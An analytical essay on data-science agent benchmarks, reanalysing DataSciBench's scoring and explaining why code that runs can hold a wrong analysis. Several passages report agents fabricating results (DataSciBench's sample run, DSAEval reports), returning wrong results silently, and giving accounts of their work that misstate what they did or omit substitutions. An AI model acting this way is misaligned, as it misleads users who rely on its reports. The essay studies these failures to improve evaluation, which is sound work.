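According to the paper, the success rate covers ten runs per task. A run on a BigCodeBench prompt passes if the agent's function produces the same output as the reference function, and a run on any other prompt passes if it meets every check. The table separates these two groups of prompts for seven of the models. All figures are percentages, with the success rate listed before the completion rate.

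| Model | 167 BigCodeBench prompts | 55 other prompts | All 222 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 / 85.1 | 19.8 / 17.9 | 66.3 / 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 70.1 / 76.9 | 12.6 / 13.5 | 55.9 / 61.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.1 / 71.1 | 12.7 / 17.4 | 50.6 / 57.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5 / 73.6 | 8.0 / 11.1 | 47.5 / 58.1 |
| o1-mini | 35.2 / 55.1 | 13.5 / 15.4 | 29.8 / 45.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 81.4 / 56.1 | 20.0 / 9.1 | 66.2 / 44.5 |
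| GLM-4.5-Flash | 71.9 / 47.4 | 16.4 / 4.7 | 58.1 / 36.8 |

GPT-4o's overall success rate of 66.3 percent describes neither group well. The BigCodeBench prompts contribute 61.4 of those 66.3 points, and the other 55 prompts contribute only 4.9.

The models' ranking also depends on the group of prompts. DeepSeek-Coder-33B leads o1-mini by 35 points on the BigCodeBench prompts but trails it by about one point on the others. The ranking can differ between success and completion too. Over all 222 prompts, GPT-4o-mini is three points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on success but slightly behind on completion.

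Zhang and colleagues also rate 167 of the prompts easy, 30 medium and 25 hard. The models they compared average completion rates of 37.8, 6.6 and 3.8 percent on these levels. The paper describes GPT-4o and three other models as consistent across the levels. GPT-4o's figures do not support this, since its completion rate falls from 85.1 percent on the BigCodeBench prompts to 17.9 percent on the rest.

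Difficulty may explain only part of the drop. Some of the 55 prompts are demanding. The one on aerial formations, for example, asks for a graph neural network, training logs, an evaluation report and several intermediate files. But these are also the prompts without independent test cases, and at least a few of them leave important choices open. A low score could reflect a harder task or a reference answer that is only one of several reasonable ones, and the published results aren't enough to tell which.

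The sub-task scores for these prompts look much better than the completion rate. GPT-4o's completion rate is 17.9 percent, but it scores 71.8 percent on data quality, 70.0 percent on whether the requested chart exists, 54.5 percent on data accuracy and 34.0 percent on the accuracy of trained models. These scores come from only a few of the 25 categories, so the remaining checks may have failed more often. Plot validity tests properties of a chart such as the shape of the matrix it displays. All but two of the 25 models with separate results for this group score zero on it, including GPT-4o, which suggests that there were very few such checks or that one of them was faulty.

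To test DataSciBench's validity, Zhang and colleagues compare models' scores on it with their scores on two coding benchmarks. The correlation is 0.82 with BigCodeBench and 0.85 with LiveCodeBench. The correlation with BigCodeBench is weak evidence, because three quarters of DataSciBench's prompts come from BigCodeBench. A correlation for the other 55 prompts alone would be more useful.

### Why success can exceed completion

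GLM-4.6's success rate exceeds its completion rate by 22 points, and GLM-4.5-Flash's by 21.

They are the only two models with this pattern on the BigCodeBench prompts, but on the other 55 prompts, success exceeds completion for 15 of the 25 models. Most of those gaps are around two points or less. GPT-4o, for example, scores 19.8 percent on success and 17.9 percent on completion. The small and large gaps may have different causes. The paper doesn't explain either, so the explanations below are inferred from the published figures.

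The small gaps would make sense if a correct step in the 55 prompts earned one point out of two, as in the older calculation without the ground truth. The completion rate would then be at least half the success rate, as it is for all 23 of the original models. CodeLlama-7B is exactly at that minimum. Its success rate of 0.55 percent corresponds to three passing runs out of 550, and its completion rate is 0.27 percent, so it seems to have earned half marks for those three runs and nothing for the rest.

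The completion rates reported for the two newer models are too low to match their success rates, even if each success earned only half marks. GLM-4.6's success rate of 20.0 percent would require a completion rate of at least 10.0, but the reported figure is 9.1. For GLM-4.5-Flash the minimum would be 8.2, but the reported figure is 4.7.

**Pooled averages.** A pooled completion rate can fall below the success rate when a model succeeds mainly on short tasks. But the overall completion rates combine the two groups by number of prompts. For GLM-4.6:

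(167 × 56.10 + 55 × 9.12) ÷ 222 = 44.46

This matches the published figure exactly, and the same calculation reproduces the figures for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5-Flash. Pooling the checks across both groups would give this result only if the groups had the same average number of checks per prompt. Zhang and colleagues could still have pooled the checks within each group, but that would have affected GPT-4o too. On the BigCodeBench prompts, GPT-4o and GLM-4.6 have almost the same success rate (81.6 and 81.4 percent), but their completion rates differ by 29 points.

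The repository has separate grading scripts for the BigCodeBench prompts and the other 55 prompts. On the BigCodeBench prompts, success depends on a function's output, while completion depends on the list of checks. A run could therefore return the right result and still lose completion points, for example by not saving a file. This may contribute to the gap between success and completion rates, but all the original models faced the same test, and none has a success rate above its completion rate on these prompts. It also can't explain the gap on the other 55 prompts, where success and completion use the same checks.

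**Different numbers of runs.** With ten runs per prompt, a success rate is a number of passing runs divided by 2,220. GPT-4o's rate of 66.31 percent corresponds to 1,472 runs, which is not a multiple of ten. The rates of the three models added in 2026 all correspond to whole prompts:

- GLM-4.6: 147 of 222
- GLM-4.5-Flash: 129 of 222
- DeepAnalyze-8B, a small model trained for data science: 133 of 222

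This could mean that each prompt had only one run, or that a prompt counted as solved if any of its runs passed.

The visualization completeness scores suggest that GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.5-Flash were each tested with three runs rather than ten. On the BigCodeBench prompts, the score of every one of the 23 original models is a whole number of passes out of 390, as 39 checks with ten runs each would produce. GLM-4.6's 65.81 percent can't come from one run or ten, since it would be 25.67 passes out of 39 or 256.7 out of 390. It matches 77 out of 117, or 39 checks with three runs each. GLM-4.5-Flash's 47.01 percent matches 55 out of 117. Several other sub-task scores of these two models also fit three runs and not ten.

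Zhang and colleagues most likely counted a prompt as solved if at least one of three runs passed, but averaged the other scores over all three. The success rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts in both groups for both models: 136 of 167 and 11 of 55 for GLM-4.6, and 120 of 167 and 9 of 55 for GLM-4.5-Flash. If these rates were also averages over three runs, the number of passing runs behind each would have to be a multiple of three, and the chance of that happening for all four is about 1 in 81.

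Such a rule can produce large gaps between success and completion rates. If an agent passes a prompt once and gets nothing right in the other two runs, the prompt adds a full point to success but a third of a point to completion. On the 55 prompts, this rule can explain the reported rates only if half marks also apply. Without them, GLM-4.5-Flash's nine solved prompts would imply a completion rate of at least 5.5 percent, which is higher than the reported rate. With both rules, the minimum is 3.3 percent for GLM-4.6 and 2.7 percent for GLM-4.5-Flash, and the reported rates are above these minimums.

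A comparison with GPT-4o-mini points the same way and suggests that completion also changed. On the BigCodeBench prompts, the two models have similar sub-task scores:

| Measure, BigCodeBench prompts | GPT-4o-mini | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| Plot validity | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Data accuracy | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Chart exists | 55.9% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of trained models | 56.8% | 47.2% |
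| Average of these five | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| Completion rate | 71.1% | 56.1% |
| Success rate | 63.1% | 81.4% |

GLM-4.6 and GPT-4o-mini have nearly the same average over the five sub-task scores, but GLM-4.6's success rate is 18 points higher and its completion rate is 15 points lower. Counting a task as a success if any run passes would raise the success rate. The lower completion rate would fit a stricter count that gives no credit for steps that run but miss the requirements. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate is well above its average sub-task score, as it would be with partial credit, while GLM-4.6's is close to its average.

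If this is right, the success rates of about 66 percent for GLM-4.6 and GPT-4o are not comparable. GPT-4o's is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over the prompts, while GLM-4.6's would be the share of prompts it solved at least once in three tries. GLM-4.6's chance of success in a single run would be lower. The run-by-run results would settle whether this reading is correct.

DeepAnalyze-8B differs from the other two additions. Its success rate of 59.9 percent is below its completion rate of 66.2 percent, as it should be, so a single run per prompt would explain why the success rate corresponds to a whole number of solved prompts. The 2026 version does not split the model's results by source. The model's figures are also older than those of the other two, as *DeepAnalyze* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported identical ones in October 2025.

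### Newer results on the same tasks

Most of the models in the 2026 version date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. In July 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues published DataSciBench results for newer models in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*. They tested SciDisco-14B, which they trained by rewarding each verified step of an analysis. The completion rate is higher than the success rate in every row of their table.

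The last column below estimates the average completion rate of unsuccessful runs. It is calculated from the other two as (c − s) ÷ (1 − s), where c is the completion rate and s is the success rate, and assumes that successful runs earn full marks.

| Model | Success | Completion | Completion in unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.6% | 76.6% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.8% | 72.1% | 29% |
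| Intern-S1-Pro | 59.5% | 67.6% | 20% |
| SciDisco-14B | 56.2% | 61.0% | 11% |
| DeepAnalyze-8B | 46.8% | 57.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.9% | 63.4% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.4% | 45.9% | 20% |

SciDisco-14B's success rate is ten points higher than GPT-5 Mini's, but its completion rate is more than two points lower. GPT-5 Mini fails more often, but it gets about a third of the available credit when it fails, compared with about a ninth for SciDisco-14B.

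Training Qwen3-14B to produce SciDisco-14B raised the success rate by 24 percentage points but the completion rate by only 15. Unsuccessful runs scored about a fifth of the available points before training and only about a ninth afterward.

Scores from different papers are harder to compare. DeepAnalyze-8B has a success rate of 59.9 percent in its developers' paper and 46.8 percent in Xu and colleagues' table, a difference of 29 solved tasks out of 222. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from the agent setup, the model's settings or the version of the grader. Their figures for GPT-4o match the original 2025 ones after rounding, so Xu and colleagues probably copied them. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini may therefore have run under different conditions, which makes the table weak evidence that GPT-4o solves more of these tasks.

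DeepPavlov, a developer of open-source language software, maintains a modified copy of Zhang and colleagues' DataSciBench repository. The copy reduces the runs per task from ten to three, limits the agent to five attempts per sub-task and includes what its developers call corrected metric calculations. DeepPavlov's *Merge requests* page dates the adaptation to March 2026. Scores from this copy are not directly comparable with those from the original code.

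Even the models Xu and colleagues tested are well behind the current ones. *Argo-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark of data agents on large company workflows, covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others. Claude Opus 5.5 leads overall, while GPT-6 Astra is best at forecasting. Neither the 2026 version of DataSciBench nor Xu and colleagues' table includes any of these three models, so their success rates on DataSciBench's 222 tasks remain unknown.

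## Why code that runs and files that exist can hold a wrong analysis

An agent can finish every step without an error and save every file, yet never carry out the analysis. In the sample run in DataSciBench's code repository, the agent had to fine-tune a sentiment classifier and report on its performance. The log that Zhang and colleagues published marks every step as successful, although the agent trained nothing, found no evaluation data and made up the results.

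The missing file did not stop the run because the agent's code caught the error, printed "File not found" and ended normally. A comment in the code calls the final report's four figures sample data, but the PDF contains only the figures. Checking the report's arithmetic would not reveal the problem, because the F1 of 0.84 is what a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.92 would give.

The success marks mean only that the code ran. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* calls runs like these "silent failures", meaning that the agent stops without an explicit error but its output is wrong or incomplete.

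### The gap in the benchmarks of 2024

Several benchmarks from 2024 measured separately whether agents delivered output and whether it was correct, and found a large gap between the two. The models tested are now old, but their results show the gap clearly.

In *DA-Code*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave agents 500 tasks, with an average of almost six files each, and allowed 20 steps per task. Their "completion rate" is the share of tasks for which the agent produced any result within the 20 steps, so it is close to a valid-output rate and does not measure the share of points earned over all steps. They also report how much of the generated code ran, and a score for the results, which gives partial credit only for trained models.

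| Model | Produced a result | Code that ran | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 76.8% | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 77.7% | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 97.7% | 75.7% | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.8% | 72.2% | 22.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.2% | 55.1% | 15.4 |

GPT-4 produced a result for nearly every task but earned less than a third of the available credit. Its completion rate was higher than the share of its code that ran, because an agent whose program fails can read the error message and try again.

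Most of the successes came within the first five to ten steps. With more steps, more agents finished, but the share of tasks with a score above zero hardly rose.

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks taken from 44 published papers in four sciences. An agent must write a complete Python program for each task. Execution is valid if the program runs without an error and saves its output under the correct name. Success also requires the output to meet a criterion specific to the task. In one task, a model that predicts drug toxicity must score at least 0.77 on test data.

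Chen and colleagues tested models in two setups. In direct prompting, the model writes the program in one pass and never runs it. In self-debug, it runs the program, sees the result or error message, and revises the code. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published rates, which use the best of three attempts at each task.

| Model | Valid / success, direct | Valid / success, self-debug | Valid programs that succeed, direct | Valid programs that succeed, self-debug |
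|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.4% / 5.9% | 80.4% / 13.7% | 20% | 17% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 47.1% / 13.7% | 83.3% / 23.5% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 52.9% / 11.8% | 83.3% / 22.6% | 22% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.0% / 17.7% | 92.2% / 32.4% | 35% | 35% |
| o1-preview | 70.6% / 34.3% | 92.2% / 42.2% | 49% | 46% |

Self-debug made many more programs run, and success rose roughly in proportion. For most models, the share of running programs that gave a correct result hardly changed. This makes sense because a crash produces an error message, while a wrong result usually doesn't.

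Help with the analysis itself, by contrast, raised agents' scores but made them less likely to produce a valid program or a result. When Chen and colleagues gave the self-debug agents notes from subject experts, Mistral Large 2's success rate rose from 23.5 to 27.5 percent, but its valid-execution rate fell from 83.3 to 78.4 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also succeeded slightly more often and ran validly less often. One reason is that the notes recommended specialized tools, which the models used incorrectly. Another is that without the notes, an agent that did not know how to solve a task sometimes wrote a program that ran but did little, such as saving an empty figure. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect on a subset of 100 DA-Code tasks. With a plan written by a person, the agent's score rose from 31.5 to 39.7, while the share of tasks with a result fell from 99.5 to 97.7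 percent.

So the valid-output rate can fall while the analysis improves, and a developer who tries only to maximize that rate might reject a helpful change.

### When the output is a prediction

Prediction tasks need another measure of quality, since a weak forecast is not exactly wrong. DSBench's modeling tasks use the relative performance gap, which places the agent's model between a baseline and the best known result:

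relative performance gap = average over all tasks of max(0, (p − b) ÷ (g − b))

Here p is the score of the agent's predictions, b is the baseline's score and g is the best score. If the baseline in a competition has an accuracy of 0.60, the best entry 0.90 and the agent 0.75, the agent gets (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.5. Despite the word "gap", higher is better. An agent that does no better than the baseline gets zero.

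GPT-4 in the AutoGen framework submitted predictions for 87.8 percent of the 74 modeling tasks, and its relative performance gap was 45.5 percent. Code written by human contestants reached 65.0 percent on the same measure, across the 22 competitions where the benchmark's builders could still run it.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with human contestants by awarding medals according to Kaggle's thresholds. Each agent had up to 24 hours per competition. Bronze requires a place in the top 10 percent in a competition with at least 1,000 teams, or the top 40 percent in one with fewer than 250.

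Nie and colleagues applied the same thresholds to newer competitions in DSGym, which has a hard prediction set of 54 competitions on subjects such as computer vision, chemistry and fraud detection. Their validity test checks only that the file exists and has the required columns and number of rows.

| Benchmark | Model and agent | Valid submission | Above human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
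| MLE-bench | o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| MLE-bench | GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| MLE-bench | GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLE-bench | GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| DSGym, hard | GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) | 85.7% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| DSGym, hard | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| DSGym, hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 4.8% | 0% |
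| DSGym, hard | Kimi K2 | 69.0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made valid submissions at the same rate on the hard set, but GPT-5.1 beat the median contestant three times as often. The counts behind these rates are small. The DSGym percentages in the table are consistent with 42 competitions rather than 54, so GPT-5.1's 4.8 percent medal rate would be two medals.

The gap between valid submissions and medals also overstates how much of the work was bad. Chan and colleagues note that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. A forecast that places 300th out of 1,000 wins nothing, but it may be good enough for a shop planning its stock. The share above the human median is a more reasonable guide to whether a model is usable, although it too depends on who entered the competition.

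### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Valid submissions have become almost routine. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports them in 96.89 percent of cases on the full MLE-bench. The quality of submissions has also improved a great deal. *EurekAgent* (2026) describes an agent that won medals in six of seven MLE-bench competitions, with a single run in each. All seven came from the benchmark's low-complexity set, for which an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, so the result is not directly comparable with o1-preview's 16.9 percent medal rate on all 75 competitions.

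A medal does not prove that the analysis is right either. *Praxist* (2026) reports another agent's results on all 75 competitions. For nine of them, the results exclude the previous best attempt and everything it was built from, and use a submission from a clean run instead. The medal result fell in four of those nine.

On analysis tasks, the gap is smaller than in 2024 but still large. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on DA-Code, KramaBench and DABStep, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On DA-Code, their own agent, RADAR, beat the best existing agent, DS-STAR, by 6.5 points, a relative gain of 14 percent. Those figures imply scores of about 53 for RADAR and 46 for DS-STAR, compared with 30.5 for GPT-4 in 2024.

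Yan and colleagues then examined DS-STAR's failures. DS-STAR delivered a result in all but 84 of the 1,054 tasks. But 580 runs scored zero, and in 405 of those the agent had returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. Those 405 results were 42 percent of everything it delivered. DS-STAR has a self-verification loop, so at least one round of checking missed these errors.

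The widest gap appears in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026). Zhang and Branson chose eight neuroscience papers with large recordings of brain activity in mice, and asked agents to convert each paper's data into a common format. The researchers' program would then train a decoder, a model that predicts the animal's behavior or the state of the experiment from neural activity. The agents had the paper, the original code, a detailed prompt and up to 24 hours. Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) each made three attempts per paper.

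All 48 runs produced data in the right format and trained a decoder, but only 11 matched the researchers' reference solution on every measure, such as the number of trials and neurons and the accuracy of the decoder. This standard is strict, and some differences from the reference were harmless. In one case, Codex gave a time variable in seconds where the reference used minutes. But two people who rated 1,236 decisions the agents made also found few runs without a mistake. Zhang and Branson write that the failures were "rarely simple execution errors". Most concerned scientific judgment, such as which trials or neurons to include, what time resolution to use, or what a variable meant.

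One of those mistakes improved a score. In a run on data from the Allen Brain Observatory, Claude Code grouped the recordings into time bins so wide that much of the neural dynamics was lost. A decoder trained on the converted data performed better than one trained on the reference data, so a benchmark that graded only the decoder would have ranked the faulty conversion above the reference conversion.

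Zhang and Branson later also tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. AI judges that had the reference solutions gave Opus 5 with a revised prompt the highest average score for individual decisions, 91 percent. No configuration eliminated errors from whole runs.

### How a clean run goes wrong

The simplest way for code to run and still produce a wrong analysis is to catch an error and carry on, as in DataSciBench's sample run. This is good practice in ordinary software, where someone may read the message later. But an error is often an agent's only sign that something is wrong, and catching it removes that sign unless the agent reads the printed output and acts on it.

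Some faults never raise an error. If an agent filters a table for "United States" and the column uses "USA", the query runs and returns no rows. Yan and colleagues describe a run in which joining two tables silently dropped a whole year because the year was missing from one of them. In another, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so every entry in the first list was paired with every entry in the second, producing a well-formed table with 25 rows instead of five.

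When the intended method fails, an agent may fall back on a default value. In a genetics example from Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had to find which of 2,000 genes varied most between donors after controlling for cell type. The calculation timed out, and the agent answered with the first gene on its list. In a competition on self-driving cars, the same model had to estimate the position and angle of every car in a set of street images. The image-processing library it tried to use was not installed, and two attempts to count the cars by other means failed. It then predicted 11 cars for every image, all in the same median position. The submission was valid but beat fewer than 5 percent of the human entries.

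Other agents invent the missing results. *DSAEval* (2026) describes final reports with specific accuracy values and model settings that no executed code had produced. *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, has a separate failure label for synthetic or placeholder output and for values that conceal a failed analysis. Invented results are worse than defaults in that they can be entirely plausible. An accuracy of 0.85 is ordinary, whereas nobody would believe that every street has 11 cars in the same place.

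Substitutions are harder to judge. One of Nie and colleagues' biology tasks is to compare gene expression in blood and lung tissue, but the dataset has no cells labeled as blood. Qwen3-Coder used lymph node cells instead and reported a distance of 0.1761, while the reference answer was 0.0668. The experts who wrote the reference had also used a substitute, spleen, which is a more common stand-in for blood. Any numerical answer therefore required a substitution, but the agent chose a poor one and did not mention it in its answer, so a reader would have taken 0.1761 as a figure for blood.

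Agents also tend to stop once they have a solution that works. Chan and colleagues told all their agents to use the full 24 hours to improve their scores, but OpenHands and MLAB sometimes stopped within minutes. AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until the time is up or it has generated 500 candidates. With GPT-4o, AIDE had only slightly more valid submissions than OpenHands but twice as many medals. Persistence may not be the only reason, because AIDE was the only one of the three designed for Kaggle competitions.

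Nie and colleagues call this tendency a simplicity bias and argue that technical obstacles make it worse, since an agent that cannot install a library or hits a time limit often falls back on a basic method. But a basic method is not always a mistake. In a competition to forecast traffic to about 145,000 Wikipedia pages, GPT-5.1 compared several simple forecasts on 62 days of held-back data. The median of the previous 30 days had the lowest error, so the agent submitted that and finished just above the human median. Nie and colleagues list this run under low-effort heuristics, which seems harsh because the agent had tested its choice against alternatives. There was no comparable test in the run with the 11 cars.

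Most of the failed runs lack testing. MLE-bench has a tool that agents can use as often as they like to check whether their file is valid, but they did not always use it, even though their prompts encouraged them to. In early trials, Zhang and Branson found that agents guessed what a field meant from its name and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. The researchers then required the agents to keep a worksheet and compare sources before writing any conversion code, but the agents still made unchecked assumptions. GPT-5.1 made a similar mistake in one of Nie and colleagues' tasks, which involved comparing two types of breast cell, LHS and LASP. It picked the columns "LHS_sub" and "LASP_sub" because the names looked right. Those columns held subtypes, and the correct labels were in another column, so the agent named the wrong gene.

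Errors of this kind now account for a large share of failures. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) sorts a sample of failed runs by cause. For GPT-5.5, faulty analysis code accounts for 44 percent and failure to find the right data for 33 percent. Crashes, timeouts and missing software therefore account for at most 23 percent, and that remainder also includes cases in which the agent misunderstood the question. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), 57 percent of the runs that finished with a wrong answer had a suitable plan and the right data but an error in the implementation. In one case, a search pattern meant to find a book's year of publication matched part of its ISBN.

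An agent's written explanation may not reveal the error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it excluded trial accounts, although its query included them. Finding that mistake requires reading the query.

Automatic checks can catch some of these faults. RADAR makes the agent declare the inputs of each operation and compares them with what it has already recorded about the data. For example, it rejects a merge of two tables without a pairing rule, or a filter for a value that does not occur in the column. Yan and colleagues report that silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR. Errors in transforming the data dropped from 12.4 to 3.7 percent of delivered results, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. A program can detect that a join will produce 25 rows from two lists of five, but detecting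 that the user wanted revenue per customer rather than total revenue is much harder.

### What a valid-output rate is still good for

The valid-output rate is still worth publishing alongside the success rate because it helps to locate failures. An agent that leaves no readable file needs a different fix from one that leaves a wrong analysis.

The medal rate in MLE-bench does not show how often an agent submits an invalid file or no file at all. o1-preview made a submission in 98.4 percent of its attempts but a valid one in only 82.8 percent, so about one attempt in six ended with a file that the grader could not accept. A developer could prevent many of these failures by making the agent run the validation tool before it stops. GPT-4o with AIDE made no submission in 29 percent of its attempts.

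*AgenticDataBench* divides failures into ten categories. Seven correspond to skills such as data analysis or modeling. The other three are running out of total time or steps, exceeding the limit for a single step, and failing to repair an error after seeing the message. The paper attributes these three to a poor fit between the model and the software around it. A developer may be able to improve that fit without changing the model.

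Differences in a quality score can also come from how often agents submit predictions. On DSBench's modeling tasks, with both models running in AutoGen, GPT-4 scores 45.5 percent on relative performance gap and GPT-4o mini scores only 11.2 percent. But GPT-4 submitted predictions for 87.8 percent of the tasks and GPT-4o mini for 23.0 percent. If missing submissions count as zero, the average among submitted predictions is 52 percent for GPT-4 and 49 percent for GPT-4o mini, so most of the difference in their overall scores comes from how often they submitted. GPT-4o mini may have managed only the easier tasks, so the models it built are not necessarily as good as GPT-4's. Still, its failure to submit would be the first thing to fix.

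Someone who relies on an agent needs to know whether it tends to fail by producing no file or a wrong one. A missing file is obvious, so the user can run the task again or do the work by hand, but they may base a decision on a wrong file without noticing the error. Where success requires a valid output, the valid-output rate minus the success rate is the share of tasks that end with a readable but wrong result.

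In Chen and colleagues' results, two agents had almost equal success rates but produced wrong results at very different rates. Programs that o1-preview wrote in one pass succeeded on 34.3 percent of the tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with self-debug succeeded on 32.4 percent. But o1-preview's programs ran validly on 70.6 percent of the tasks and Claude's on 92.2 percent, so o1-preview left a wrong result on about 36 percent of the tasks and Claude on about 60 percent. For a user who can't check the analysis, o1-preview was therefore the safer of the two, even though its code crashed more often.

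## Why agents that pass most steps still fail whole tasks

An agent can do most of its work correctly and still produce few usable results. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 100 tasks that required loading raw data and building tables from it. About 84 percent of the columns it produced were correct. But a table passes only if all its columns are correct, and 33 percent of the required tables passed. Only 18 of the 100 databases were correct throughout.

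Agents have lower pass rates on whole tasks than on individual steps partly because each additional step is another chance to fail. The rest of the gap depends on how an error in one step affects the others and how the grader scores those errors.

### One wrong join key

Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants to know whether the size of a customer's order predicts whether they will order again. It has a file of 10,000 orders and a file of 4,000 customers that records who ordered again. The agent has to load both files, clean the orders, join the two tables, train a model and write a report.

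Loading and cleaning go well and leave 9,500 orders. For the join, the agent needs a key, a column that determines which rows belong together. Both files have a column called "id", so it uses that. But in the order file "id" is the order number, and the customer's number is in another column. Order numbers run from 1 to 10,000 and customer numbers from 1 to 4,000, so thousands of them match and the join runs without an error. The join attaches order 217, for example, to customer 217, who probably didn't place it.

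The rest of the work is competent. The agent splits the joined table into training and test data, fits a sensible model and measures its accuracy correctly. The model shows no link between order size and repeat orders, because the join has destroyed any link that was in the data. The agent reports this result faithfully, and the shop may cancel its discount for big spenders.

Checking the row count would have exposed the mistake, because the correct join has 9,500 rows, one per order, while this one has about 3,800. Zanoli and colleagues recommend that agents look for unexpected changes in the row count after every join. In their audit, they traced 442 wrong columns to mistakes by the agent, and 157 of those came from the wrong type of join, typically one that dropped valid rows or created spurious combinations.

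### Two ways to score the later steps

The joined table, the model and the report all fail if the grader compares the agent's own files with the reference. The agent then passes two of the five steps, or 40 percent, although it made only one mistake.

Alternatively, the grader can supply correct input before each step. The agent then receives the reference joined table before it trains the model, so it fails only the join and passes four of the five steps, or 80 percent. The shop can't use the output of the original run, whichever method the grader uses.

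The table extends the example to many runs, under the assumptions that the agent passes each step at the rate in the second column when the step's input is correct, and that an error makes every later step fail.

| Step | Pass rate on supplied correct input | Pass rate on the agent's own earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 95% | 95% |
| Join | 70% | 66.5% |
| Model | 90% | 59.9% |
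| Report | 95% | 56.9% |
| Average | 90% | 75.6% |

The success rate for the whole task is 56.9 percent, the same as the last step's rate on the agent's own output.

When steps are scored on the agent's own output, the report looks like the weakest step, although the agent is good at writing reports. Perfecting the report step would raise the success rate only from 57 to 60 percent. Improving the join from 70 to 90 percent would raise the success rate to 73 percent.

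Scoring each step on supplied input correctly identifies the join as the weak step, but the average score of 90 percent doesn't show that 43 runs in 100 fail. Supplied input also makes some steps easier. For example, a reference file of cleaned orders shows the agent how to treat missing prices. And an agent that starts each step afresh can't notice an earlier mistake and go back to fix it, which is a valuable ability in a long analysis.

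In this simple case, dividing each step's pass rate on the agent's own output by the previous step's rate in the same column gives its pass rate on correct input. For the join, that is 66.5 ÷ 95, or 70 percent. This works only when the steps form a single chain and every inherited error makes the next check fail. For example, a chart of average order values by region does not depend on the join with the customer file, and a check that only tests whether a report file exists will pass whatever the report contains.

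A grader could also run the reference code for a step on the agent's own earlier output and compare the results. In the shop's case, the grader would train the reference model on the faulty joined table, and the agent would get credit for sound modeling without needing supplied data. This requires working reference code for every step, and that code must handle whatever column names and formats the agent chose.

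### Loading the data and building the tables

*ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) scores the early and late parts of an extract, load and transform (ELT) pipeline separately. In each of 100 tasks, the agent first collects data from sources such as databases, web services and flat files, and loads it into a data warehouse. It then writes SQL queries that turn the raw data into the tables the task specifies. The loading score is the share of tasks in which all the source data arrives correctly. The transformation score is the share of the 203 specified tables, across all tasks, that match the reference in every column.

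In the first version of the paper, the best agent, Spider-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 57 percent on loading and 3.9 percent on transformation. In the published version, the best transformation score is 11.3 percent, from OpenHands CodeActAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Failed loading explains little of Spider-Agent's low transformation score. The agent scored 3.9 percent because it built eight tables correctly. If the tasks that loaded properly contained a proportional share of the tables, about 116, it still built only 7 percent of those correctly.

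Zanoli and colleagues later repeated the test with a newer model in one of the original agents, SWE-Agent. They also ran a simpler ReAct agent, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. After the first runs, they audited the benchmark, corrected its grading rules and removed 30 columns with unreliable reference answers.

| Agent and model | Grading | Loading | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
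| SWE-Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 37% | 1.0% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 96% | 22.7% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrected | 96% | 32.5% |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 98% | 20.2% |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrected | 98% | 32.5% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, loading was nearly solved, so almost all the remaining failures began in the transformation stage.

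A comparison with systems that translate questions into SQL prompted the audit. Those systems exceed 81 percent accuracy on related tests, but the tests start with data already in a database, so in effect they supply correct input. They are also graded in smaller units, whereas an ELT-Bench table has about 12 columns on average and fails if any of them is wrong.

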